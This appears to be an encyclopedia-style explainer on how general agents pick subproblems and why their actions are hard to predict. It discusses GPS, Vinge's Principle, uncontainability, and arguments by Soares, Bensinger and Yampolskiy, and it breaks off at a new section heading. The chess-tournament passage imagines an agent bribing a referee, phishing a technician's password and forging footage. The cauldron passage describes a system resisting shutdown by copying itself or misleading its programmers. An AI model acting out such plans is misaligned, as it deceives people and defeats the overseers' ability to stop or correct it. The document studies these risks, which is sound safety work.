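# How a general agent chooses its subproblems, and what that means for predicting its behaviour

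## What it means for an agent to choose its own subproblems

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that chooses actions for their expected effects. Most goals take more than one step, so an agent usually has to solve smaller problems along the way, called subproblems or subgoals. For example, someone who wants to be in another city tonight has to find a train and a way to get to the station. With a simple program, the programmer decides in advance which subproblems it can take on. A general agent pursues goals across many domains, including ones its builders never had in mind. It can take on subproblems that nobody listed for it. This matters for safety because a developer may know such an agent's exact goal and still not know what it will do next.

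The strongest version of the idea is that only physics limits an agent's choice of subproblems in advance. This claim has no canonical statement. Its parts come from early work on problem-solving programs, the economics of limited rationality, and writing on AI risk. Whether it is true depends on what counts as an option.

### Agents, goals and plans

Writers on AI safety mostly define an agent much as Arbital's *Standard agent properties* does. (Arbital was an online reference site, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote much of its material on AI safety.) On this definition, an agent has a model of the world, revises it as information comes in, prefers some outcomes to others, and picks actions by comparing the consequences it expects from them. Philosophers sometimes require less. *Options as mentalia* (2026), an abstract in the philosophy of action, requires at minimum that the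 system itself select among competing courses of behaviour, which a chess program does.

A goal is an outcome that the agent prefers enough to work for. A plan is a sequence of actions that pushes the world toward some state that is hard to reach. This definition comes from *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, by Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk. Bensinger counts thoughts and written text as actions, so a system that only produces text can have plans too. A subproblem is an intermediate problem that an agent takes on because solving it helps with the main goal. The option set is all the courses of action open to the agent, whether or not anyone has thought of them.

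### Working backwards from a goal

Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote in the magazine *Computers and Automation* (1959) that a problem exists when someone wants an outcome and does not immediately know how to get it. One way to find a subproblem is to start from the outcome and ask what would produce it. Their example is a father who wants to take his son to nursery school. He has to cover the distance to the school, and he can do that by car. The car won't start and needs a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, but the people there don't know he needs one, so he has to tell them, which he can do by telephone.

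Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* describes the same pattern using letters. An agent wants Z, works out that Y causes Z, that X causes Y and that W causes X, and so it does W. Each step may require knowledge from a different field. The father's reasoning moves through travel, car mechanics, retail and telephones in a few seconds. Animals with narrow skills can't do this. A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but neither can look at the other's work and build a stronger dam with a honeycomb structure. The father's reasoning also shows why subproblems are hard to guess from outside. An observer who knew only that he wanted to reach the nursery school would not have thought it likely that he would telephone a garage.

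### Means-ends analysis in the General Problem Solver

Newell, Shaw and Simon turned this kind of reasoning, which they called means-ends analysis, into a computer program, the General Problem Solver (GPS). GPS works on objects and operators. An operator turns one object into another, as a saw turns logs into boards. In chess the objects are positions and the operators are legal moves. In formal logic the objects are formulas and the operators are rules for rewriting them. The program runs on three types of goal, and the method for each type calls on the others:

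1. To transform object *a* into object *b*, GPS compares the two, picks out the most important difference, and sets the goal of reducing it. If that produces a new object *c*, the remaining goal is to transform *c* into *b*.
2. To reduce a difference, GPS looks in a table for an operator that affects differences of that kind, and sets the goal of applying it.
3. To apply an operator, GPS checks whether the object has the form that the operator needs. If it doesn't, GPS sets the goal of transforming the object into that form, which leads back to step 1.

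In a small proof from the paper, GPS has to turn "R and (not-P implies Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". It compares the two formulas and finds that R is on the left in the first and on the right in the second. The table links differences of position to a rule that swaps the two sides of an "and", and applying it gives "(not-P implies Q) and R". Now the left part has an "implies" where the target has an "or". The first rule in the table that changes connectives cannot take an "implies" as its input. To use it, GPS would have to remove another difference of the same kind, so it drops that goal because it is no easier than the one it came from. The next rule rewrites "A implies B" as "not-A or B", which gives "(P or Q) and R". Swapping P and Q then completes the proof, after three rewriting steps and sixteen goals.

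Nobody had told GPS to swap the sides first. It chose that subproblem while it ran, and in this sense machines have picked their own subproblems since the 1950s. But people had written down the twelve operators, the six kinds of difference, the ranking of those differences by importance and the table connecting differences to operators. Newell, Shaw and Simon noted that a program could fairly easily work out the table from the other lists. Every subproblem GPS could pose in logic was one of the three goal types with items from those lists filled in. For the father's errand, someone would have had to supply a table linking distance to cars, dead cars to batteries and batteries to shops. Newell, Shaw and Simon had "some hope" that GPS might one day manage common sense of that sort.

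### Why subproblems save so much work

If an agent has *b* possible actions at each step, it has *b* to the power *d* possible plans of *d* steps. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1955) estimates that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, allow about 10^24 legal variations, which corresponds to a *b* of roughly 32. A computer that checked a billion variations a second would need more than 30 million years to check them all.

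If the sixteen moves are divided into four stretches of four, with a known position to aim for at the end of each, one stretch has 32^4 variations, about a million, and the four together have about 4.2 million. Newell, Shaw and Simon made the same argument in general terms when they wrote that replacing one long problem with several short ones can cut the difficulty "by whole orders of magnitude". The saving depends on aiming for the right intermediate positions. A plan built from the wrong ones may be impossible to carry out, and Newell, Shaw and Simon counted the time lost on such plans as a real drawback. Not every problem-solver needs subgoals, and in 1959 no existing chess or checkers program made essential use of them.

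### Lists that people write and models that agents learn

People gave GPS its lists. *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a paper on agents that learn from reward, deals with the case where nobody writes them. The paper points out that the world has too many states for an agent to handle one by one, so the agent has to plan with larger units of behaviour, each consisting of a way of acting and a rule for stopping. Researchers in this field call such a unit an "option", but "skill" is the better word here because an option set contains much more than skills. The paper calls where these skills come from "the critical question", and its answer is subtasks. The agent solves each subtask to produce a skill, learns what the skill leads to, and uses that knowledge in planning.

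Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, has proposed that the agent pose its own subtasks. NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture* describes his design as a repeating cycle of five steps. The agent constructs a feature of its experience, poses a subtask based on that feature, learns a skill that solves the subtask, learns a model of what the skill does to the world, and plans with the model. In an MIT lecture covered by the student newspaper, The Tech (2026), Sutton insisted that this growth has to happen at runtime, while the agent is in use, and not only during design. No one would have written the list of subproblems for such an agent. Oak is a proposed design, though, and most working systems fall well short of it.

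AgentOWL learns how its world works but still chooses its subproblems from a list that researchers wrote. *Joint Learning of Hierarchical Neural Options and Abstract World Model* (Piriyakulkij, Lehrach and colleagues, 2026) describes how it learns skills in three Atari games and a simulated block-stacking task. The agent learns a model of what its skills do, and when it cannot reach a goal, a language model suggests a subgoal that might help. AgentOWL mastered more goals with less practice than the systems it was compared with. But the language model could pick only subgoals that the agent already knew how to achieve, and all of those came from the researchers' list. The researchers had selected a few rooms in each game by hand, made a goal of touching each object in those rooms, and put the goals in order of difficulty. The learned model also predicts only whether goals on that list are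 met.

What an agent's model covers matters at least as much as who made it. Bensinger contrasts a general reasoner with AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. AlphaGo can consider sequences of board positions but not sequences of states of the physical universe. It may well find moves that surprise its makers, but it could not find a plan to exploit an opponent's tiredness however long it searched, because no arrangement of stones represents tiredness. A general reasoner can consider the physical world, but nobody can simulate that world in full detail as one can a Go board, so the reasoner has to choose how coarsely to model each part. Its wider model also contains more options, and it can examine a smaller share of them. Bensinger argues that it must direct much of its computing power at the tiny subset of questions that bear on its problem.

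### A chess game in a room

Suppose an agent plays White in a tournament game of chess against a human. There is a referee, and cameras record the room.

We can first treat this as a formal game in which White's goal is a position where Black's king is checkmated. White could force mate with a second queen, and to get one, it has to move a pawn to the last rank. For the pawn to get through, Black's rook has to leave the file, and White can lure it away by offering a bishop. Each of these steps is a legal move or a position that legal moves produce. The full list of continuations is extremely long, but the rules determine what belongs on it.

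The same game can also be treated as an event in a room, with the goal that the tournament records a win for White. Black can lose by resigning, running out of time or forfeiting. Arbital's *Real-world domain* mentions making funny faces to distract the opponent. White could also offer him money, drug him, move a piece while he looks away or bribe the referee. Or White could alter camera footage so that Black seems to be getting help and the referee rules that he has forfeited. That would take the password of the technician who runs the cameras, who might give it up in response to a message that appears to come from his employer. This plan involves tournament rules, video, computer security and human trust, but no chess moves. Getting the password would also serve many other goals, which is the kind of regularity that the instrumental convergence thesis describes.

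The wording of the goal rules some of this out. If White must deliver checkmate by legal moves, a forged forfeit doesn't achieve the goal. Making faces still works, because a distracted opponent plays worse legal moves. A goal stated entirely in chess terms therefore limits what counts as success, but White can still pursue it by actions off the board.

A messy setting does not necessarily open up an agent's options in this way. Arbital's example is a robot car, which must handle deer on the road and burst tyres but responds to them all by steering, accelerating and braking. If the car ran a hedge fund and used the profits to hire a human driver, its options would come from what Arbital calls the real-world domain, which contains all of reality.

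Settings like the tournament room are called "rich domains". A domain is rich, relative to us, when it is too large and irregular for us to search fully and the rules we know do not let us easily rule outcomes out. Tic-tac-toe on paper is not rich, since anyone can work through all of it, but tic-tac-toe against a person is, because a player can bribe or distract the opponent. Formal chess falls in between, since nobody can search it fully but its rules exclude everything except legal moves. Arbital adds that more thinking must be able to produce better results in a rich domain. Guessing a long random password therefore does not qualify, however many possibilities there are, because a near miss gives the guesser no sign of being close. Vinge's Principle, which holds that one cannot predict the exact actions of a smarter agent, applies to rich domains.

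### Four sets of options

"The agent's options" can mean at least four different things, and the claim about physics is true of only one of them.

| Set | What fixes its boundary | In the chess tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Listed: what the designers wrote down | The designers | The legal moves |
| Physical: what the agent can carry out | Physics, and the body, tools and connections the agent starts with | Anything its outputs could set off, by way of the opponent, the referee or the network |
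| Known: what the agent can represent | What it has learned and can imagine | Bribery, if it knows about bribes; a fault in the clock, only if it knows about the clock |
| Searched: what it has time to evaluate | Time, computing power and search method | Perhaps a hundred lines of play and nothing else in the room |

The physical set includes whole plans as well as single actions. The robot car can't hire a driver today, but it could if it first earned the money. A designer's list doesn't prevent such plans unless something enforces it, such as a connection that can carry only legal moves. The physical set also includes actions and plans that neither the designers nor the agent have thought of.

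Simon distinguished the alternatives objectively open to an organism from the ones it "considers", which he treated as a subset. *Options as mentalia* disputes that picture. It argues that an option is a mental representation of a course of behaviour that the agent takes to be feasible for itself. A painter deciding what to paint does not pick from a stock of existing pictures, and people deliberate about things they wrongly believe they can do. If that is right, the known set can contain options that the physical set lacks, because an agent can seriously consider a plan that physics forbids. The account also distinguishes two reasons why an agent might overlook something it could do. It may be unable to imagine the course of action, or it may imagine it but judge it infeasible. For example, one chess agent may never have come across bribery, while another knows about bribery but doesn't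 regard it as something an agent like itself could do.

"Constrained only by physics" therefore describes the physical set fairly well, but not what an agent will consider. Physics also limits computation, but that limit is far above the computation available to any real machine, and it does not determine which plans the machine examines. The physical set is vastly larger than the set an agent considers. When Simon worked through two chess positions with a sensible method of search, he had to look at fewer than 100 of the 10^24 legal variations. If the agent in the tournament room has a thousand possible actions at each step instead of 32, sixteen steps allow 10^48 plans, and the agent can still look at only as many as its time allows.

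The set of alternatives an agent searches also changes as it works. In a RAND Corporation draft of his paper, Simon (1953) suggested that an organism considers a narrower range of alternatives when good ones are easy to find and a broader range when they are scarce. A player would then have no reason to think about the referee while there was an obvious winning move, but might start to when losing. Simon was describing living organisms, and an artificial agent might not search the same way.

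## The view that the choice is open-ended and cannot be foreseen

Simon's suggestion lets an observer guess when an agent will widen its search, but not what it will come up with. Several writers on AI risk think that observers cannot work this out in advance for an agent smarter than they are. The best known are Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI); Nate Soares, its president; their colleague Rob Bensinger; and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville.

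On this view, an agent with even a modest goal can always find another subproblem to work on, and people cannot tell beforehand which subproblems a smarter agent will choose. These two claims need separate arguments, because an agent with endless subproblems could still be easy to predict if, for example, it just kept buying more of the same machine.

### Vinge's Principle

The argument about prediction is named after Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who had in mind a story about the first human with amplified intelligence but never wrote it. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes Vinge's account, in which he says that every writer who imagines an intelligence greater than their own meets this problem.

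Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* applies the idea to Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov. If you knew exactly where Deep Blue would move in any position, you could play those moves yourself and do as well as it does. So anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue cannot know all its moves. The programmers gave up their ability to foresee its play when they made it better than themselves.

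The principle covers only predictions of exact moves, and only in domains too complicated for perfect play. In tic-tac-toe, for example, a smarter player can't improve on the moves everyone already knows. The principle is also limited to predictions that people make "without machine aid", which is an important qualification.

The argument works for chess because a player's strength lies entirely in the moves they choose. It also applies to subproblems, perhaps more strongly. Knowing the intermediate positions drastically shortens a chess search, so someone who could reliably name the positions a stronger player was aiming for would already have most of that player's advantage, and a cheap computer could supply the rest.

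An observer can still predict most of an agent's choices but miss the ones that matter. If a spectator guessed each of Deep Blue's moves with 90% reliability, and the guesses were independent, he would foresee every move of a forty-move game about 1.5% of the time. If he played those guesses himself, he might lose every game, because the moves he missed could be the ones that won. Similarly, a developer could foresee nine in ten of an agent's subproblems and miss the harmful one.

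Yudkowsky and Soares restated the principle in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). The book's thesis, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), is that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. The supplement's page *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* replaces Deep Blue with the newer chess program Stockfish 17. Yudkowsky and Soares could not predict Stockfish's moves in a match against them, but they could easily predict the winner, and they expect the same of AI systems that act in the real world. The page adds little to the older argument, and it answers the question in its title with "In some respects, but not in every respect."

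### Cognitive uncontainability

An agent can also surprise people without being smarter than they are. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, named the broader condition in which we cannot hold all of an agent's possible strategies in our minds, and so cannot say precisely what it can and can't do. The condition depends on the observer and the domain. A novice can't imagine every move a strong chess program might play, so the program is uncontainable for them on the board. It is easy to contain in the wider world, where the novice knows it won't physically knock over the pieces.

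Superior intelligence is the classic cause of uncontainability, but Yudkowsky describes another. An agent that is less competent than people overall may still search a part of a rich domain that people handle badly. In the tournament room, White might play chess badly and yet notice a fault in the clock that nobody else had thought to look for. Vinge's Principle would not apply to such an agent, but its choice of subproblem would still be unexpected.

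The strong form of the condition involves facts that the observer doesn't know. Yudkowsky imagines people of the 11th century who want to cool a house. They would see the point of running cool river water over surfaces near the house, but they would not recognise a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution unless someone ran the machine or explained it. They would not know that compressing a gas heats it and letting it expand cools it, or that electricity can drive the compressor, so the sketch would not show them how the machine works.

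The example works even better for subproblems than for finished solutions. If the 11th-century observers knew a modern engineer's exact goal and watched her work, they would see her look for copper tubing, then a gas with a suitable boiling point, then a way to seal a joint. Each step is sensible, but the observers could not have predicted any of them, and even after seeing all three they could not say how the steps related to cooling a house.

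People disagree about how closely our own position resembles this. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) collects arguments on both sides. One argument for strong uncontainability is that people of the 10th century could not contain those of the 20th, although both belonged to the same species. Another is that it would be a remarkable coincidence if ours were the first generation to know the true laws of the universe. Human psychology also seems to have many undiscovered pathways. The argument against strong uncontainability is that people know some domains well enough to set firm limits. For example, chemists are justified in believing that no agent, however smart, will turn lead into gold with non-radioactive reagents.

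The historical comparison probably proves less than it seems to. Nine centuries of work by a great many people separate the observers from the air conditioner, and the observers, unlike us, had no tested theory of heat from which to work out what was impossible. But physical limits exclude only some outcomes and leave open a huge number of routes to the rest. An air conditioner breaks no physical law. The same reply can be made to the objection that even a superintelligence can't break the laws of physics. Yudkowsky and Soares take up that objection in their book, as *Resources for Chapter 6* notes.

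*real is rich* states the view more cautiously than its reputation suggests. It holds that almost all real-world problems are rich or might be. It assigns a probability of at least 1/3 of being cognitively uncontainable for us to each superintelligence that has more options than an oracle that only reports what can be proved in standard set theory. If the true figure were close to 1/3, we would more likely than not be able to cognitively contain a given system, but few engineers would accept those odds.

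### The cauldron

Uncontainability concerns what an agent could do, but it does not explain why an agent with a small, finite job would look for unusual things to do. Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, addresses this with a scene from the film *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron.

In Soares's version, Mickey writes a program for the broom. The score is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't. The program spends some time looking through the available actions, estimates the expected score of each, and picks one that does relatively well. The goal looks modest because the broom gets no extra points for extra water.

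But the broom is never completely certain that the cauldron is full. If it assigns a probability *p* to success, its expected score is 1 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = *p*, so it maximises its score by making success as probable as possible. At 99.9% it can still do better by fetching another pail, in case the cauldron has a leak or "full" means slightly above the brim, and it will always try to use any spare resources to raise the probability further. Someone might also switch the broom off before the job is done, so preventing that becomes a subproblem too. Soares mentions that a capable system might do this by copying itself to the internet or misleading its programmers.

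The first of these extra subproblems, such as the second pail, are easy to predict. Prediction gets harder as the system removes the ordinary risks, because the rest of the last 0.1% consists of unlikely events, and measures against unlikely events tend to look strange. Soares expects a system much smarter than people to find "weird and creative solutions" that are hard to anticipate.

The argument holds only if the agent maximises its score and can use spare resources without lowering that score. At 99.9% certainty, the broom can gain at most 0.001 more points, so it would stop if each pail lowered its score by 0.002. It would also stop if Mickey had told it that 99% was good enough. Soares knows this, and says that people who set such a task have in mind a system that does not "try too hard". He treats defining that formally as an open research problem. He also warns that limiting the overall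 goal may not be enough, since a large system can contain parts that maximise something of their own, such as memory efficiency.

So the open-endedness comes almost entirely from how the broom pursues its goal, rather than from the goal itself. This result is narrower than the claim that any goal generates endless subproblems, but it still covers any system that maximises an expected score and has no reason to stop.

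### A plan drawn at random

Bensinger reaches a similar conclusion without assuming anything about how the agent works. In his 2023 essay for MIRI, he considers all the plans in a formal language that would achieve some superhumanly hard technological goal, such as fast whole-brain emulation (simulating a brain on a computer in enough detail that the simulation thinks as the brain does). He imagines drawing one of these plans at random, with shorter plans more likely to be drawn, and carrying it out. He expects that this would, with very high probability, kill everyone.

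Bensinger gives three reasons why the vast majority of successful plans for such a task, though not all, would be dangerous. First, success usually requires knowledge and technology that would be enough to do many other dangerous things. Second, a plan is more likely to succeed if it also gathers resources and removes threats. Third, people are made of usable matter, depend on resources that the plan could use, and might build a rival system. He thinks the danger comes from the task itself and doesn't require a malicious planner.

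The choice of subproblems is hard to predict from the goal alone because a large set of plans could achieve it, and knowing the goal doesn't tell us which one the agent will choose. Nearly all the impressive plans people have seen came from other people, who have similar values, abilities and ways of thinking. Our sense of what a plan normally contains comes from that small sample.

Even if lethal steps make a plan more likely to succeed, most successful plans may not include them. Let *h* be the share of all plans, by weight, that include lethal steps, and suppose that these plans succeed *r* times as often as the others. The lethal share of successful plans is then *rh* / (*rh* + 1 − *h*). If one plan in a thousand is lethal and such plans succeed ten times as often, about 1% of successful plans are lethal. If they succeed 100,000 times as often, about 99% are. For a goal as hard as brain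 emulation, *r* might well be enormous, because a plan that gathers no resources has almost no chance. But a plan can gather a lot of resources without killing everyone, and Bensinger doesn't estimate either *h* or *r*.

Bensinger also needs a premise about actual machines, since nobody proposes to choose plans at random. He holds that current machine learning is heading towards systems whose plans resemble random draws more than they resemble the work of a civilisation of brilliant humans. An obvious objection is that training adjusts a network step by step and favours some kinds of solution over others, rather than sampling at random. Language models also learn from an enormous quantity of human writing, so their plans should start out fairly close to human ones. One could even ask a model how a person would do the job, then follow its answer.

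Bensinger replies that a system need not be like a human to imitate humans well, just as it need not be like a cloud to model clouds. If imitators ever became able to invent brain emulation, he would expect most of them to be alien optimisers that happened to be good at imitation. He concedes in a footnote that neither random plans nor human planners approximate machine-learning systems well. But he still holds that our optimism about plans comes from everyday life, where we trust plans because they are weak or because human brains with the usual human psychology produced them. He says that machine-learning systems lack that psychology and won't stay weak.

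After this concession, the remaining claim is that trained systems draw their plans from a different distribution than people do, which seems right. But a different distribution can still be narrow, and the two sides disagree about whether training on human text passes on some of the relevant human habits. Bensinger thinks safe machinery would have to sample from a much narrower space of plans that are still powerful enough to be useful, and he doubts that anyone knows how to build such machinery.

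### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy goes further than the others and offers a proof. By unpredictability he means that nobody can "precisely and consistently" foresee the particular steps by which an intelligent system will pursue its objectives, not even someone who knows its final goals. Yampolskiy then argues by contradiction, in a single short paragraph that comes to five lines:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
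2. Then that person can make the same decisions.
3. So that person is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, which contradicts line 3.
5. So line 1 is false, and the superintelligence is unpredictable.

He reprinted the proof unchanged in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). The proof is the Deep Blue argument without the chess setting, and most of its problems come from leaving that setting out.

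Line 1 has to mean all decisions. If it meant only some of them, line 3 would not follow, since a beginner can predict that a grandmaster will recapture a queen without being a grandmaster. The conclusion is then only that a person will fail to predict at least one decision, which is compatible with getting 999 out of 1,000 right. Yampolskiy later conceded much of this. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, a survey of such theorems, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) mark the proof as not fully rigorous and put a question mark over its definition of "superhuman". They note that it does not exclude predictions that are imperfect but good enough, and they ask how much imperfect predictability would be sufficient.

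Line 2 holds in chess, where anyone who knows a move can play it, but it is less reliable elsewhere. Someone might correctly predict that an agent will send ten thousand individually written messages in the next minute and be unable to do the same. Line 3 fails because a person can predict and copy a decision without having the skill that produced it. A player who has read an engine's opening book, for example, knows its first ten moves without being able to work them out.

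A defender can fairly reply that an opening book doesn't cover every position. In a new position the spectator has no recorded move to copy, and if the only way to know the best move is to solve the position, then predicting it requires the player's ability. Yampolskiy says that the limitation is most pronounced in novel domains. Restricted to such cases, the argument seems sound to the extent that the agent finds the best move and no shortcut exists. But it then covers only hard, unfamiliar decisions, and a general agent also makes a great many easy, familiar ones.

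A chess engine can be superhuman overall and still misjudge some positions. The post *generalisation isn't actually that important* describes a position in which a superhuman engine recommended a line as winning because it came out ahead in material. When the players stepped through the line move by move, the engine found that it was a draw. Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network engine, did no better on such positions. A person who knows about this weakness can predict some of the engine's mistakes by understanding the position better than the engine does.

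According to *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, experts can also understand most moves by AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and plays better than they do. That is, they can explain why a move is a leading candidate, but not necessarily why AlphaZero preferred it to the next one. This narrows the list of likely moves but falls well short of predicting the move.

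The gap between an agent and its observers can also shrink. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero's internal representations and chose positions that illustrated them. Four of the world's top grandmasters studied the positions, and all four then did better than before. Four players is a small sample, and none came to play like AlphaZero, but part of what made the program surprising was knowledge that people could acquire. "Smarter than any person" therefore compares an agent with what its observers have learned so far.

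*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) offers better terms for the question that Brcic and Yampolskiy left open. It considers an observer who has watched an agent in one environment and wants to predict its decisions in another. The agent is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision, by showing that some alternative would certainly serve the agent better. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all decisions but one. The Deep Blue argument counts against strong predictability across all of a smarter agent's behaviour, but not against weak predictability. Weak predictability is a valuable guarantee if the decisions the observer can rule out are the unsafe ones.

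The remaining option is to run a copy. A reader of Arbital's page on the principle objected that one could predict Deep Blue's exact moves by carrying out all its computations by hand on paper. This is true in principle, but a person who performed one step a second would need almost 32 years to reproduce one second of a machine that performs a billion steps a second. A second computer would solve this problem, because an identical program given the same position and the same random numbers will produce the same move.

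Whether using a copy of the superintelligence counts as prediction is partly a matter of definition, but the proof depends on the answer. If it counts, a person with a copy can predict the superintelligence's decisions, and line 3 becomes the claim that the person and the copy together are as capable as the original. That claim is true, so the proof no longer reaches a contradiction. The proof therefore needs the phrase "without machine aid", which Arbital includes and Yampolskiy leaves out.

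Developers test chess programs by running copies of them, but copying is much less useful for a general agent. The copy has to receive the same inputs as the original, including other people's reactions to what it does. If the copy can act on the world, running it is as risky as running the original. *Taming the Fire of Intelligence* makes this point about learned goals, which developers can discover by running a chess system but cannot safely discover by running a dangerous one. Even with a list of the copy's actions, a developer may understand them no better than the 11th-century observers understood the copper tubing.

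### What Rice's theorem adds

Yampolskiy supports his proof with Rice's theorem, a result in computability theory that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem concerns properties of what programs do, as opposed to how their code looks. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can correctly determine for every possible program whether it has the property.

The reason goes back to Alan Turing's halting problem. No general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program will eventually stop. Suppose someone had a checker that could always determine whether a program ever calls a certain unsafe function. They could take any harmless program, write a new program that runs it and then calls the unsafe function, and give the new program to the checker. The new program calls the unsafe function if and only if the original stops, so the checker would solve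 the halting problem and therefore cannot exist.

Yampolskiy describes the theorem as showing that no effective method can decide whether "a program" will exhibit a particular behaviour. The theorem rules out only a method that works for all programs, which this wording obscures. Alfonseca and colleagues used the same mathematics in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, and many press reports took the paper as proof that safe AI was impossible. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge replied in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is perfectly predictable, and engineers have proved much larger programs correct, including an operating system. Similarly, mathematicians can prove particular statements, such as Pythagoras' theorem, even though no procedure can prove or refute every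 mathematical statement.

The theorem also applies to programs of any intelligence, and it would limit a superintelligent checker just as it limits a human one. So it can't explain why a less intelligent observer should fail where a more intelligent one would succeed, which is what Vinge's Principle claims. Nor does the theorem apply to bounded questions, such as whether a given program calls the unsafe function within its first billion steps on a given input. That is always decidable, because one can run the program for a billion steps in a sealed test.

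Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated the point about particular programs. They assumed that a superintelligence might run arbitrary programs, in which case checking it would mean checking all of them. CSER replied that engineers could build a system that doesn't do this, and that useful problems don't require arbitrary programs. A person with paper and pencil could in principle carry out any program, but people mostly carry out the ones that serve some purpose. *Taming the Fire of Intelligence* accepts that people can build a reliable calculator even though a general test is impossible. But it says developers must prove that their system will never run arbitrary computations.

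Recent papers mostly repeat the theorem and state its conditions more clearly. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) concludes that no verifier can certify that an AI system able to carry out any computation will behave safely on all possible inputs. It adds that the theorem does not cover properties of a program's description, such as having at most 100 states. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) reports Agarwal's result that checking an alignment property over all inputs is decidable but NP-hard for feed-forward networks, which pass each input through a fixed series of layers. NP-hard means that no known method handles every case in time polynomial in the size of the problem. The paper accepts that some restricted systems may be easy to verify, and rejects only the hope of a general procedure for open-ended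 conditions.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) argues from Rice's theorem that there is no way to test an arbitrary finished system for alignment. It proposes building systems whose architecture guarantees alignment and ensures that they always halt after finitely many steps. A guaranteed halt would remove the obstacle that the halting problem creates, but it would not be enough to predict which subproblems a system will take on before it halts. *Taming the Fire of Intelligence* treats it as an open question whether a system can be flexible enough for general intelligence and still constrained enough for its makers to predict.

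## The view that outcomes and common subgoals can be foreseen

The arguments from Deep Blue and Rice's theorem concern what an agent will do at each step. An observer may do better at predicting where the agent will end up, or which kinds of subgoal it will pursue on the way. Most writers who think nobody can foresee a smarter agent's moves also think people can say a good deal about its outcomes and subgoals.

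### Unsure of every turn, sure of the airport

In Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence*, a friend drives a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor doesn't know. At each junction, the visitor can't predict which way the friend will go. He is still confident that they will reach the airport, even without knowing where in the city they started. His confidence depends on knowing that his friend wants him to catch the flight, knows the city and plans well enough to get him there.

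Astronomers predict the positions of the planets by running a model forward step by step. The visitor can skip the steps because his friend will pick whichever turns lead to the airport. If a road is closed, his friend will take a different route there. One commenter on the essay thought there was nothing strange about this, since every thermostat works the same way. If you set one to 20°C, you can predict the temperature of the room but not when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The comparison seems right, and it shows that the prediction holds only if the system is able to reach its goal. It fails if the boiler is too weak for the weather, just as the visitor's fails if his friend is a bad driver.

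Yudkowsky also imagines Garry Kasparov playing an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their styles apart, so he would guess the same move for either in any position. His belief that Kasparov is the better player affects only his forecast of the result.

Forecasts of this kind depend on knowing the agent's goal. The rules of chess specify the goal, but developers who train a system know only what they rewarded, and the system may have learned to pursue something else. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and came to value the keys as well. When researchers put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. A prediction based on the intended goal would have been wrong about both the outcome and the steps.

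### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

A thought experiment on Arbital shows that a forecast of the result can contain information that forecasts of the moves leave out. Suppose you are playing chess against Deep Blue, and before each of its moves you assign a probability to every legal move. Your probabilities can be well calibrated even if you know very little. If there are 20 legal moves and you give each 5%, they are well calibrated because exactly one of the 20 will happen.

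RandomBlue is a hypothetical chess program that draws each move at random from the probabilities you would have assigned to Deep Blue's moves. In any position, your forecast for the next move is the same for both programs, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

For example, suppose that in ten positions during the game, two moves look equally good to you, although one wins and the other loses. You give each move a 50% chance. If Deep Blue calculates far enough ahead, it finds the winning move all ten times. RandomBlue has a 1 in 2^10 chance, or about one in a thousand, of doing the same.

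When Deep Blue plays a move you thought unlikely, your prospects get worse, because it compared that move with the alternatives and probably found something you missed. Your prospects improve when RandomBlue plays an unlikely move, because it has probably just drawn a bad one.

The two expectations can differ only because you cannot compute all the consequences of what you know. Chess has no hidden information, so an observer with unlimited computing power could follow every line of play to its end and know which of the two moves wins in each of the ten positions. That observer would assign the winning move a probability of 100%. RandomBlue would then always play it too, and the observer would expect the same result against either opponent. Your 50% figures leave out your belief that Deep Blue's choice will depend on which move wins.

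The visitor in the car has no map, so no amount of thinking would tell him the turns. A driver who chose turns at random, weighted by the visitor's guesses, would get lost. In chess, by contrast, the observer can lack only the computation needed to predict the moves. In general, an observer can be sure of the outcome but unsure of the steps whenever the agent knows, or can work out, something that the observer can't.

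Another commenter objected that a pinball always ends up in the hole at the bottom, although nobody can predict its bounces and nobody considers gravity intelligent. The best reply was that the probabilities of the individual bounces are enough to work out where the ball will end up. A ball whose bounces were drawn at random from those probabilities would reach the hole too. To predict the outcome of Kasparov's game, one needs to know not only the probabilities of the moves but also that he is trying to win.

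### Subgoals that serve almost any goal

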